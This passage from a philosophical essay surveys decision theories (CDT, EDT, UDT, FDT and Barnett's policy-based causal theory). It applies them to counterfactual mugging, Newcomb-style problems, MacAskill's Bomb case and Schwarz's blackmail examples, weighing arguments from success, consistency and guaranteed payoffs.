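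The formula also calculates each strategy's value as though the agent will certainly follow it. Meacham admits this can lead to odd advice. For example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so according to cohesive decision theory, she should go.

### Policies with causes and effects

Barnett describes a similar problem with a past choice. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, but anyone who preregistered last year gets $100 off. The best course of action over the two years was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. Now the agent can't remember whether she preregistered. If her probability that she did is p, joining is worth

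p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $(100p − 50)

so she should join only if p is at least ½. A theory whose policies also covered last year's decision would tell her to join however small p was, since joining is part of the best policy.

Barnett's policy-based causal theory avoids this by treating two policies as different only if they assign different acts to the decision at hand. Its formula is

EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(policy = a)) × U(o)

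where o runs over the outcomes and Cr is the agent's credence. The "do" comes from the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that we set the policy by hand to one that chooses a, leave everything that came before it alone, and recalculate whatever it influences. CDT makes the same calculation with the act in place of the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the two theories can use an identical diagram. Setting the act leaves the prediction where it was, while setting the policy changes both the act and the prediction.

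A policy narrow enough to cover only copy 1's decision leaves copy 2's decision open, so Barnett's theory seems to face the same problem with numbered copies that led Dai to revise UDT1. Barnett doesn't discuss this problem.

For the policy to have causal effects, it must be a physical thing with a place in time. Barnett identifies it with the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, such as a machine's original source code. The procedure's history therefore matters, as he shows with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

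Suppose two students each build a machine to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both machines run the same algorithm. If both students copied the algorithm from a professor's whiteboard, the writing on the board is the policy of both machines. Choosing that policy determines both moves, so each machine cooperates. If the students came up with the algorithm independently, neither machine's policy influences the other's. Each machine takes the other's move as fixed and defects, because defecting earns it 1 more whatever the other does. By the same reasoning, an agent following this theory would refuse to pay Omega if Omega's model of the agent matched the agent's procedure but had no causal connection to it.

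### Dependence on the output of a function

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in a 2017 paper, treats both pairs of machines alike. It regards an agent's decision process as a physical implementation of a mathematical function, and the agent chooses as if setting that function's output. FDT's formula therefore replaces do(policy = a) with do(output of the function = a).

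Yudkowsky and Soares call the relevant relation subjunctive dependence but don't define it strictly. In Barnett's reconstruction from their explanations, an event depends subjunctively on anything that causes it. The agent's physical act depends on the output of its decision function, and so does anything that follows logically from that output. Two machines that compute the same function therefore cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, wherever their algorithm came from.

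Subjunctive dependence is broader than causal dependence but narrower than evidential dependence. In the case of the kitten and the parasite, petting the kitten is evidence of infection. But whether the agent is infected doesn't depend on the output of its decision function, so an FDT agent can pet the kitten, as a CDT agent would.

Barnett notes that in the full version of FDT, the agent's observations are an input to the function. The agent chooses what the function should return on that input, but still considers the branches in which the input would have been different. This is why an FDT agent pays Omega and, in transparent Newcomb, leaves the thousand dollars behind when it can see the million. Schwarz rejects the verdict on transparent Newcomb in *On Functional Decision Theory*, for the same reason two-boxers give in the original problem.

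Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that UDT needs logical dependence as well as a choice among policies. In one of their cases, a researcher has obtained an agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if studying the code makes him confident that the agent will pay. Soares and Fallenstein hold that an agent following a causal theory would pay even if it chose among policies, because nothing it does now can affect code that the researcher already has.

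Barnett replies that this dates the policy too late. In his theory, the policy is the agent's original source code, which did influence the researcher's copy. An agent that adopts a policy of refusing therefore never receives the threat. Both sides agree that the agent should refuse, but they disagree about whether causal dependence is enough to get that result. Barnett's reply works here because the researcher studied the agent's own code, but it wouldn't work if the researcher had written identical code independently.

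The theories can now be compared by whether the agent updates before it evaluates its options and by what it treats as depending on its choice:

| Theory | Does the agent update first? | What depends on its choice | Does it pay Omega? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Yes | Effects of the act | No |
| EDT | Yes | Whatever the act is evidence for | No |
| TDT | Yes | Consequences of its computation's output | No |
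| CDT with the toss forgotten | No | Effects of the act | No |
| Cohesive, causal version | No | Effects of the strategy | Only if the strategy can influence the prediction |
| Cohesive, evidential version | No | Whatever the strategy is evidence for | Yes |
| Policy-based causal theory | Not on what it observes after its policy is in place | Effects of the policy | Yes, if the policy influences the prediction |
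| FDT | No | Consequences of its function's output | Yes |
| UDT | No | Consequences of its output (UDT1) or policy (UDT1.1) | Yes |

### What would follow from an impossible output

Logical dependence raises a problem that causal dependence doesn't. A deterministic procedure has exactly one output for each input. Suppose an agent's procedure returns "pay" when Omega asks. To compare paying with refusing, the agent has to suppose that the procedure returns "refuse", which contradicts a mathematical fact. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so this supposition implies both that Omega would reward a refusal with a billion dollars and that it would pay nothing. As Barnett points out, FDT could then recommend any act.

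Soares and Fallenstein examine an attempt to avoid this by having the agent search for proofs. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through its policies and adopts the first one for which it can prove "if my program returns this policy, this outcome results". In the blackmail case, the best outcome is to lose nothing. The agent can't prove that paying leads to this outcome, but it can prove that refusing does, because the researcher doesn't threaten agents that refuse, so it refuses.

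But an "if" statement of this kind is also true whenever the program doesn't return the policy in question. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always returns Low, which leads to an outcome worth 1. Returning Med would lead to an outcome worth 2, and returning High to one worth 3. Since we can prove that the program never returns Med, we can also prove that if it returned Med, the outcome would be worth 3. A search that tries Med before High will therefore select Med as the best policy.

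An agent that applies the search to its own program avoids this problem. If it could prove that it won't adopt a policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, so it would adopt the policy. That would contradict the proof, so if the underlying mathematics is consistent, no such proof exists. But the agent must be able to tell whether a proof exists, which no real computer can always do. The method also fails if the agent can't prove what a policy leads to, for instance because chance is involved. If the agent uses probabilities instead, it has to condition on an output that its program certainly doesn't return, which means dividing by zero.

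A UDT agent can also lose out to an opponent who is worse at predicting. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that UDT agents are powerful predictors, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. It took his 9 as given, although he wrote it only because of what he expected the agent to do. With a good account of dependence, we could say whether the agent was right to take the 9 as given.

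In their 2014 paper, Soares and Fallenstein found no satisfactory account and weren't sure that one exists. Yudkowsky and Soares later called the problem technical rather than philosophical, since people often reason sensibly about mathematical claims whose truth they don't know. This view has some force, because nobody has a precise analysis of causation either, as Barnett concedes, and few people consider that a decisive objection to CDT.

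Barnett nevertheless prefers to suppose that the agent has a different procedure, rather than that its actual procedure returns something it doesn't. His supposition is false but not impossible. However, he then has to decide which facts about the agent belong to its procedure. His example is a brain lesion that disposes people to smoke and also causes cancer. If the lesion were part of the policy, an agent would treat giving up smoking as a way of not having the lesion. He regards the lesion as one influence on the policy, not part of it, but admits that the line between a policy and the influences on it looks "worryingly arbitrary".

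The agent in counterfactual mugging does not need a general account of what depends on its choice, because the thought experiment specifies how reliably Omega predicts what the agent would do. If that reliability is high enough, paying is the better policy under any account consistent with it. Outside such thought experiments, the agent has to work out for itself what depends on its choice. It might meet an opponent that copies its moves only 80% of the time, or one whose program computes the same function as its own in an unfamiliar programming language.

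## Arguments for keeping to the policy

Someone who has just seen tails can follow every step of the UDT calculation and still ask why it should govern what they do now. Defenders of paying have three main answers. Agents who pay do better than agents who refuse. Refusing contradicts what the agent would have wanted before the toss. In a slightly different game, refusing leaves the agent poorer however the coin lands.

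### The argument from success

The first answer extends the one-boxers' appeal to their riches:

1. Averaged over both results of the toss, agents who would pay end up richer than agents who would refuse.
2. This comparison is fair, because Omega responds to what agents would do, whatever theory they follow.
3. If one way of deciding makes agents richer than another in a fair comparison, it is the more rational of the two.
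4. So it is more rational to decide in a way that leads to paying.

The second premise excludes cases where a decision theory does better only because people are rewarded or punished for accepting a particular theory. In the forum discussion *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, one writer imagines a government that tortures everyone who accepts FDT, and another replies that we could invent a similar punishment for any theory. Greene rules out such cases by requiring that the conditions for a reward make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. Similarly, if someone poisoned all the patients who took a flu drug, their deaths wouldn't show that a placebo works better. Omega meets Greene's requirement because it would also reward a follower of CDT who had signed a binding contract to pay, or someone who would pay because he thought it brought good luck.

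Two-boxers reject the third premise, again replying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Lewis adds in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because no millions were available when they chose. His point applies at least as well to counterfactual mugging, since nobody can get the $10,000 after tails, whatever they do or would have done.

But Lewis doesn't think his reply should convince one-boxers. He imagines a predictor that promises a million to anyone it expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. The promise gives that choice the higher expected return, so EDT now counts it as rational, and the story is contradictory. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that a predictor could knowingly make them poor for being rational. Lewis calls this a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the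 argument from riches leaves the debate unresolved.

The same contradiction protects people who follow the best policy. If Omega announces a large enough reward for some policy, that policy becomes the best one ex ante, so they adopt it.

### Testing acts and testing theories

Greene wants to treat decision theory as an experimental science. He takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who considered a game in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory could support only a random pick, which wins half the time, but a large majority of people name heads and so do much better. Schelling thought the best rule we can find for such a game is rational, whatever its rationale. Greene likewise judges ways of deciding by their average results in imagined trials where the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to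 think.

An experiment on Newcomb's problem could vary either the agent's act or the agent's decision theory. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything it doesn't influence, including the contents of the opaque box, taking both boxes always yields an extra $1,000. If we vary the theory and start the trial when the agents adopt it, the predictions change with the theory, and agents whose theory recommends taking one box tend to get the $1 million. Greene attributes the whole dispute over Newcomb's problem to the choice between these experiments. He favours testing theories, because he finds it odd to treat an agent's rationality as one more obstacle to its goals, alongside bad luck and false beliefs.

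Greene doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging. If we test acts there, the trial starts after tails and refusing wins by $100. If we test theories, the outcome depends on which agents we count. No theory influences the coin, so a controlled trial would show both groups the same mixture of results:

| Agents compared | Average for those who would pay | Average for those who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
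| Everyone | +$4,950 | $0 |
| Those who saw heads | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Those who saw tails | −$100 | $0 |

The first premise uses the top row. An agent that Omega is asking for $100 knows that it belongs in the bottom one.

Medical trials suggest a way to choose between the rows. If a drug kills the frailest patients in the first week, comparing only the survivors will make it look better than it is, because the drug affected who survived. For the same reason, we shouldn't compare only the hitchhikers who got home, since their policies affected whether they did. But a drug doesn't change a patient's blood type, so if it helps people on average but harms those with type B blood, a patient who knows she has type B should refuse it. Similarly, the agent's policy doesn't affect whether the coin lands tails. Greene's method therefore gives some support to the narrower rule suggested by the hitchhiker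 case, under which the agent pays the driver but refuses Omega.

A defender of paying can point out that the drug would help type A patients whether or not type B patients took it, whereas Omega rewards people on heads only because they would pay on tails. Nobody can have the gain in the middle row without being willing to accept the loss in the bottom one. That is a good reason to consider the rows together before the toss, but it is less clear why someone who already knows which row they are in should do so.

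In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells proposes a different test of fairness. He describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people also tend to take one box, one-boxers end up richer, but only because they had better opportunities, and taking one box cost them $1,000. Wells thinks the same is true of the original problem if the predictor relies on some feature of the brain that one-boxers tend to have. Greene could reply that adopting a different theory might change the predictor's forecast but would not change anyone's eye colour.

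Wells's test counts against paying Omega. He holds that wealth is a guide to rationality only among agents who have equal opportunities when they choose. Everyone who sees tails has the same two options with the same results, so by this test the extra $100 shows that those who refuse chose better. *Riches and Rationality* supports the same conclusion. In its dialogue, the two-boxer Chloe protests that her one-boxing opponent had more money in front of her, and eventually decides that rationality shows in the wealth an agent creates, regardless of how much it ends up with. After tails, an agent that pays creates nothing and loses $100.

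But equal opportunity doesn't always count against following the best policy. In another of Wells's cases, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has set a light according to both the contents and its forecast of the agent's choice. Whether the light is on or off, seeing it would make buying the box better news than taking it for free, so an EDT agent that looked would buy. The EDT agent foresees this, so it pays $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. An agent that follows the ex ante optimal policy gains the same amount, because no policy can affect what is in the box.

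The appeal to success therefore needs another principle to support it. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is sympathetic to judging a theory by the utility it achieves, but argues that this standard is underspecified and that FDT does badly by it. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni 2024) argues more generally that "winning", however it is defined, offers little guidance without further assumptions. In counterfactual mugging, the assumption needed is the choice of row.

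### The argument from consistency

We can also compare the agent with its earlier self:

1. Before the toss, an agent that considered the game would want to pay if the coin landed tails.
2. After tails, it has the same goals as before, and nothing has happened that it hadn't allowed for.
3. An agent with the same goals should change its verdict about what to do in a situation only if it learns something that it hadn't allowed for.
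4. So after tails, the agent should still want to pay.

The first premise is about what the agent *would* want, since Nesov's agent hears of the game too late to have actually had such a wish. Schwarz notes that binding yourself effectively turns your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan without making a decision. Wanting to be bound to pay is therefore different from thinking that paying would be a rational decision. The argument doesn't need binding, because the earlier agent would be just as pleased if its later self paid freely. But someone can be pleased by a choice without thinking it rational, as a chess player would be if her opponent blundered.

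An agent can learn which part of its plan applies without gaining a reason to change the plan. Someone on his way to the grocery store who hears that it is closed will go home, but he would have said all along that he should go home if the store was closed. This answers the obvious objection to the second premise, which is that the agent has learned how the coin landed, and learning something is usually a good reason to change one's mind. The agent's plan already covered tails, and an agent that refuses Omega abandons that part of it.

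The objector can also say that being willing to pay gave the agent an even chance of $10,000 before the toss, but gives it no chance after tails. The agent could foresee this too. If a reason can disappear without any surprise, the third premise is too strong, because it lets an agent change its verdict only when something surprises it.

One way to reject that premise outright is Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality". As Clifton and DiGiovanni describe it, you today and you tomorrow are different decision-makers. Today's self may bind tomorrow's if it can, but tomorrow's self has no duty to do what today's would have liked. The agent that sees tails can then refuse without contradicting itself, much as two people can disagree. But this view makes it harder to criticise the naive agent in the Allais tree for paying a broker twice to end up where it began.

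David Gauthier's later view is less drastic. According to Greene, Gauthier first held that if following a plan maximises expected utility at one time, the agent should carry it out later. By 1993 he had adopted a weaker rule, that an agent should keep to a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never committed itself. The hitchhiker still pays, since without her commitment she would be in the desert. The agent that sees tails refuses, since without a commitment it would keep its $100. A country whose threat has failed doesn't retaliate either. Greene objects that agents following this rule do badly in problems that involve threats, presumably because nobody believes the ones they make.

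Each side can accuse the other of assuming what it wants to prove. Defenders say that paying does better on average, but that average includes the $10,000 on heads, and the two sides disagree about whether that money should count. Critics leave it out because the agent knows that heads didn't occur, which assumes that outcomes known not to have occurred should be left out. Judging each theory by its own standard doesn't settle the dispute either. An EDT agent that asks which future acts will have the highest expected utility, given what it knows at the time, will endorse EDT.

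Defenders try to break the tie by arguing that we think about such problems in advance to guide later choices, so we should adopt the rule that looks best now, while both results of the coin toss are still open. This is a strong argument for games that haven't started, and critics can accept it without paying Omega. They may even agree that an agent would rewrite itself to pay in future games. But they are asking what the agent should do once the coin has landed, and an agent facing Omega's request at that point isn't choosing a rule for later.

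Consistency also seems less decisive when the loss is larger. Suppose that on heads Omega would have saved your life, but only if you would let it cut off your hand on tails. The same premises apply, and most people value their life far more than a hand. Yet someone who would give up $100 for the sake of consistency might still be unwilling to give up a hand.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

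An agent that refuses in Nesov's game misses $10,000 on heads but saves $100 on tails. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma removes this consolation. Omega tosses a fair coin, announces the result and asks for $100 whichever way it landed. It pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other result. With a perfect predictor, the four policies give:

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected value by the prior |
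|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The two prisoners are the agent as it would be after heads and the same agent as it would be after tails. Each saves $100 by refusing, but receives $10,000 only if the other would pay. The argument is then:

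1. An agent that ignores the branch that didn't occur refuses on either result.
2. It therefore ends up with nothing on either result, while an agent that pays on both ends up with $9,900 on either.
3. It is a mistake to decide in a way that is certain to leave you poorer than another way you could have decided.
4. So an agent shouldn't ignore the branch that didn't occur.

This argument doesn't depend on averaging over heads and tails. Among agents who saw heads, those who pay end up richer than those who refuse, and the same is true among agents who saw tails, so the dispute about comparison classes doesn't arise. Omega doesn't have to be perfect either. If it is right with probability p, a policy of paying after both results is worth p × $10,000 − $100 whichever result occurs, and a policy of refusing after both is worth (1 − p) × $10,000. Paying is better when p is above 50.5%, the same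 threshold as in Nesov's game.

If an agent refuses to pay after heads, hoping to collect the full $10,000 because it would have paid after tails, it will reason the same way after tails. Omega will therefore predict a refusal in both cases.

That symmetry also provides an objection to the first premise. An agent that decides in the same way after either result can treat its present choice as evidence of what it would have done on the other one. Suppose that it has seen heads. Let c be its probability that it would have paid on tails if it pays now, and d the corresponding probability if it refuses now. With a perfect predictor, EDT recommends paying when

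(c − d) × $10,000 > $100

that is, when c exceeds d by more than one percentage point. The agent can update fully on heads and still pay, because the $10,000 would arrive in the branch it is actually in. The case then works like Newcomb's problem, and the agent can pay here and refuse in counterfactual mugging without any inconsistency. A CDT agent refuses here too, for the same reason that it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

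A defender of policies can try to weaken the correlation by making the two requests unequal, but this changes little. If Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, paying on both results leaves the agent with $9,900 or $9,800. Someone who would pay $100 might not pay $200, so a payment on heads no longer guarantees one on tails. On tails, EDT now recommends paying when the gap between the two probabilities is more than two percentage points instead of one. But few people who would give up $100 for $10,000 would refuse to give up $200, so the correlation still explains why an agent would pay.

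A much larger difference makes a better test. Suppose that Omega asks for $9,000 on tails and still asks for $100 on heads:

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$1,000 | $5,450 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$9,000 | $500 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

On tails, an EDT agent now pays only if the gap is more than 90 points, so it refuses if the gap is 60. An agent that foresees this refusal also keeps its $100 on heads, because it knows Omega won't reward it there. It therefore gains nothing on either heads or tails. An agent that follows the best policy by its prior gets $9,900 on heads and $1,000 on tails.

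Comparing whole policies isn't enough to earn this money if the agent updates first. After heads, the policy with the highest payoff is to pay only on tails, so the agent refuses to pay. After tails, the policy with the highest payoff is to pay only on heads, so the agent refuses again, and Omega pays it nothing in either case. The agent can do better only if its two choices are correlated strongly enough or if it judges policies by its prior. The unequal game therefore gives some support to UDT that the equal game doesn't.

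Even so, paying on both results leaves the agent better off in each branch than refusing on both. Someone could accept the policy that is best by the prior for that reason and still refuse to pay in Nesov's game, where Omega offers no prize on tails and choosing by the prior leaves the agent $100 poorer in that branch.

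## The objection that the agent already knows the outcome

When Omega asks for the $100, the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, and nothing it does now can bring about heads. Paying is therefore certain to leave it worse off than refusing. Critics say that such an act cannot be rational, however good the policy behind it looked before the toss.

This objection doesn't depend on any view about how to calculate expected utility, because after tails there is no probability left to argue about.

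### Guaranteed payoffs

The philosopher Will MacAskill turned the objection into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Under this principle, an agent that knows what state it is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory has to satisfy it, because we need expected utility only when we are uncertain.

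A Bayesian might answer that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill replies that we do give probability 1 to whatever counts as our evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well. In counterfactual mugging, near-certainty is enough to make paying a loss in expectation. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it misheard the result, in which case paying will earn it $10,000. The expected value of paying is then 0.001 × $10,000 − $100 = −$90. Paying is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the chance that it misheard is above 1%.

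The principle also rules out paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, retaliating after a failed threat, and leaving the thousand dollars in transparent Newcomb. Since many people think the hitchhiker should pay, MacAskill needed a case where violating the principle looks plainly wrong.

### A bomb in the free box

In MacAskill's case, called Bomb, the agent is the last person in the universe. It has a happy life and will never meet another predictor. It must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty but costs $100 to take. The left box is free but contains a live bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict which box it would take. She put the bomb in the left box if she predicted that the agent would take the right one, and put nothing in it otherwise. She was wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and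 she left a note saying that she predicted "right".

Under both CDT and EDT, the agent pays the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT tells it to take the bomb. The reason is clear if we compare the two policies by the prior. Let V be the value, in dollars, that the agent places on its life:

| Policy | Cost if the predictor is right | Cost if the predictor is wrong | Expected cost by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
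| Take the left box | $0 | V | V × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Take the right box | $100 | $100 | $100 |

If V is the dollar value the agent places on its life, taking the left box is the better policy only if V × 10⁻²⁴ is less than $100, which means V must be below $10²⁶. That is roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. For an agent that values its life at $10 million, a policy of taking the left box has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁷. An agent that refused to accept any risk of death for money would choose the right box even by the prior, but it would also have to refuse to cross a road to collect $100.

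For nearly everyone, the ex ante optimal policy is to take the left box, even when the agent sees a bomb in it and could avoid the bomb by paying $100. MacAskill finds this recommendation much less plausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

Some of the horror comes from the bomb itself rather than the predictor. A commenter under MacAskill's post pointed out that most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Taking the left box is then the better policy if the predictor errs less than 10% of the time. If she errs 1% of the time, it costs $10 on average instead of $100. But the objection still applies, because an agent that sees the fine and follows this policy loses $1,000 to avoid paying $100.

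Bomb resembles failed deterrence more than counterfactual mugging, because the agent's policy affects whether the bomb is there. Bomb therefore also counts against the narrower rule that an agent should ignore an observation only if its own policy affects how likely that observation is. An agent following this rule refuses to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging but still takes the bomb.

### Blackmail for a dollar

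In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes the objection with a more ordinary example. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will react, though not infallible, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. He says FDT tells you to refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. He replies that you *are* being blackmailed, and that you can't choose not to be.

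A commenter objected that what FDT recommends depends on how often the blackmailer errs. Suppose that ruin would cost you $100,000 and that he blackmails only people he expects to pay. If he predicts correctly with probability p, a policy of paying costs p × $1 on average and a policy of refusing costs (1 − p) × $100,000. At 99% accuracy, paying costs 99 cents and refusing costs $1,000, so paying is the better policy. Refusing is better only if p exceeds about 0.99999. Schwarz agrees that accuracy matters, but says that FDT would still recommend refusing some highly reliable blackmailers. The conflict therefore remains, though in fewer cases.

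Another example from the same discussion involves no threat. In Schwarz's retelling, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she gave him $20 only because she had worked out that FDT would tell him to return the $9, and that she would otherwise have given him $10. If Alice predicts correctly, returning the $9 is the better policy, since it leaves Fred with $11 instead of $10. But Fred already has the $20, and he will still have all of it if he refuses to return the $9.

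Schwarz also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he prefers a miserable life to none. Schwarz concludes that, under FDT, the man should have children, although he already exists and could be happier without them. One commenter objected that the father can't have faced the same choice, because his own existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that the man needs only a reason to believe that he did. This example is less convincing than the blackmail case, because it depends on how FDT links the choices of two different people, which hasn't been fully specified.

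Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He accepts that selfish people who follow FDT often do better on average across a population. But he would rather judge a theory by its results in a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, and he thinks CDT usually does better by that test. This disagreement resembles the dispute over which agents to count in the argument from success.

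### What the predictor forecasts

Some defenders of FDT reply that MacAskill's description of Bomb is incomplete. In a comment on MacAskill's post, Wei Dai asks whether the simulated agent sees a bomb. If it doesn't, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one contains a bomb. The predictor then forecasts "left" and leaves that box empty, and the agent pays $100 only in the one case in a trillion trillion when the predictor errs. Under UDT, an agent that sees the bomb therefore takes the right box, as MacAskill thinks it should.

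Another problem is that an agent could decide to take whichever box the note says it won't take. If the predictor always left a truthful note, she would always be wrong about this agent, which contradicts her error rate. A commenter under the forum post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) worked through versions in which notes are sometimes missing or false, and concluded that FDT recommends the right box in almost all of them.

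These criticisms defeat MacAskill's example as he worded it, but they don't answer the objection behind it, because a small change to the case avoids them. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) gives a version in which the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do if it saw a bomb in the left box. It has no note or simulation, and the penalty for taking the right box is hours of cleaning up glitter rather than $100. Judged by the agent's prior probabilities, taking the left box is still the better policy for anyone who would accept a one in a trillion trillion risk of death to avoid the cleaning.

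The 2025 post denies that the agent takes the bomb "in the full knowledge" that it will burn. The predictor's simulation sees what the agent sees, so the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. If it is, taking the left box harms nobody and leads the predictor to leave the real box empty. The post compares this to waking up in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. A box in the room contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. Asking what to do after tails doesn't help if you can't tell which room you are in.

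If the agent can't tell whether it is a simulation, this reply meets the objection, because the agent no longer knows the outcome. But the reply works only if the predictor creates something that has the agent's experiences. One commenter suggested that the predictor could instead forecast the choice by carefully analysing the agent's brain. The commenter thought FDT would still recommend the left box, although the agent would have no particular reason to suspect that it was a simulation. Nesov doesn't say that Omega uses simulations.

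### Situations the policy almost never meets

Another reply is that agents who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it. Abram Demski, who co-wrote the card game between Alice and Bob, makes this point in his comments on MacAskill's critique. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that such an agent will do better than one that would take the right box. Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who loses at such odds and then calls the bet irrational. Another commenter compares the complaint to mocking people for boarding a plane that crashed.

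This is a good answer to MacAskill's claim that FDT does badly at achieving utility, but it doesn't give an agent looking at the bomb a reason to take it. The gambler has already lost and the passengers can't get off the plane, whereas the agent can still pay $100 and live. A closer comparison would be a passenger who sees that an engine is on fire and boards anyway because planes are safe on average. Defenders of FDT could reply that being willing to board burning planes doesn't prevent fires, whereas being willing to take the bomb nearly always keeps it out of the box. Critics accept this but deny that it gives the agent a reason to take the bomb once it is there.

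Rarity is no help in counterfactual mugging, because the coin lands tails half the time whatever the agent's policy.

Demski also thinks we should judge an agent by its average results over all the branches. He considers a decision problem incomplete unless it specifies how agents come to face it, and he counts every case that process could produce. In Bomb, these cases include all those where the left box is empty, and in counterfactual mugging they include the one where the coin lands heads.

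MacAskill objects that judging policies by the prior would make people ignore what they have learned. Suppose someone's prior was that she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but after tasting both she has evidence that she prefers hummus. He thinks that judging by the prior would require her to choose avocado. Demski correctly replies that, even by the prior, the best policy is to choose whichever she turns out to like. But this reply doesn't explain why an agent should use the prior to choose between two acts when she already knows the outcome of each. MacAskill denies that other branches matter at that point, so appealing to the average over all branches only restates the disagreement.

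We also have to decide which situations to include in the average. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts $1 million in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should now take both boxes, but original one-boxers get $1,000 and original two-boxers get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to expect one of these problems more than the other. A commenter replied that other people often reward us for being trustworthy, whereas demons like this are rare. Nesov's agent doesn't need to know how rare they are, because it has been told that its choice will have no other effects.

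The hitchhiker case is a stronger reply to MacAskill. Several commenters under his post noted that she violates Guaranteed Payoffs if she pays the driver once she is home. Anyone who thinks paying is rational therefore has to reject the principle, at least as a rule without exceptions. MacAskill can say that she should be the kind of person who pays, even though paying is irrational. Someone who wants to call the act rational as well could add an exception like Gauthier's later rule, which covers the hitchhiker but not an agent that sees tails or a bomb.

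Another commenter argued against Guaranteed Payoffs with an ordinary bet. A predictor bets its two dollars against your one on a fair coin toss, and you lose. It would have paid you if you had won, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after losing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, you should refuse to pay. This is counterfactual mugging with a smaller prize, and many people would pay. But you accepted the bet, so honesty gives you a reason to pay that Nesov's agent doesn't have.

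Barnett sums up the objection with a line from Gandalf, who says we need only decide "what to do with the time that is given us". Barnett still thinks we should pay, but he finds no compelling argument specific to this case and relies on the hitchhiker case instead.

### Whose money counts

The two sides may disagree partly because they imagine agents with different values. Dai thinks one version of the Bomb argument works, at least for human beings. Suppose the simulation sees a bomb too, so the agent can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. It might reason that if it is the simulation, it will vanish as soon as it chooses, so the choice makes no difference to it. If it is real, taking the left box will burn it to death, so it takes the right box. This agent has indexical values, meaning that it cares only about the person it calls "I", here and now, and not about an exact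 copy of itself.

UDT can't represent indexical values, because it assigns utility to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". An agent that follows UDT therefore has to care about its copies as well as itself. Dai thinks people plausibly have such values, which is a problem for UDT as a theory of how people should choose. He doesn't consider it a problem for AI systems, since he sees no good reason to give them indexical values.

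Another commenter objected that, before opening its eyes, even this selfish agent would want to bind itself to take the left box. Dai agreed, but noted that the agent hadn't done so and, given its values, could still claim that taking the right box was rational. He wasn't sure how to answer this claim without showing that the values themselves are wrong.

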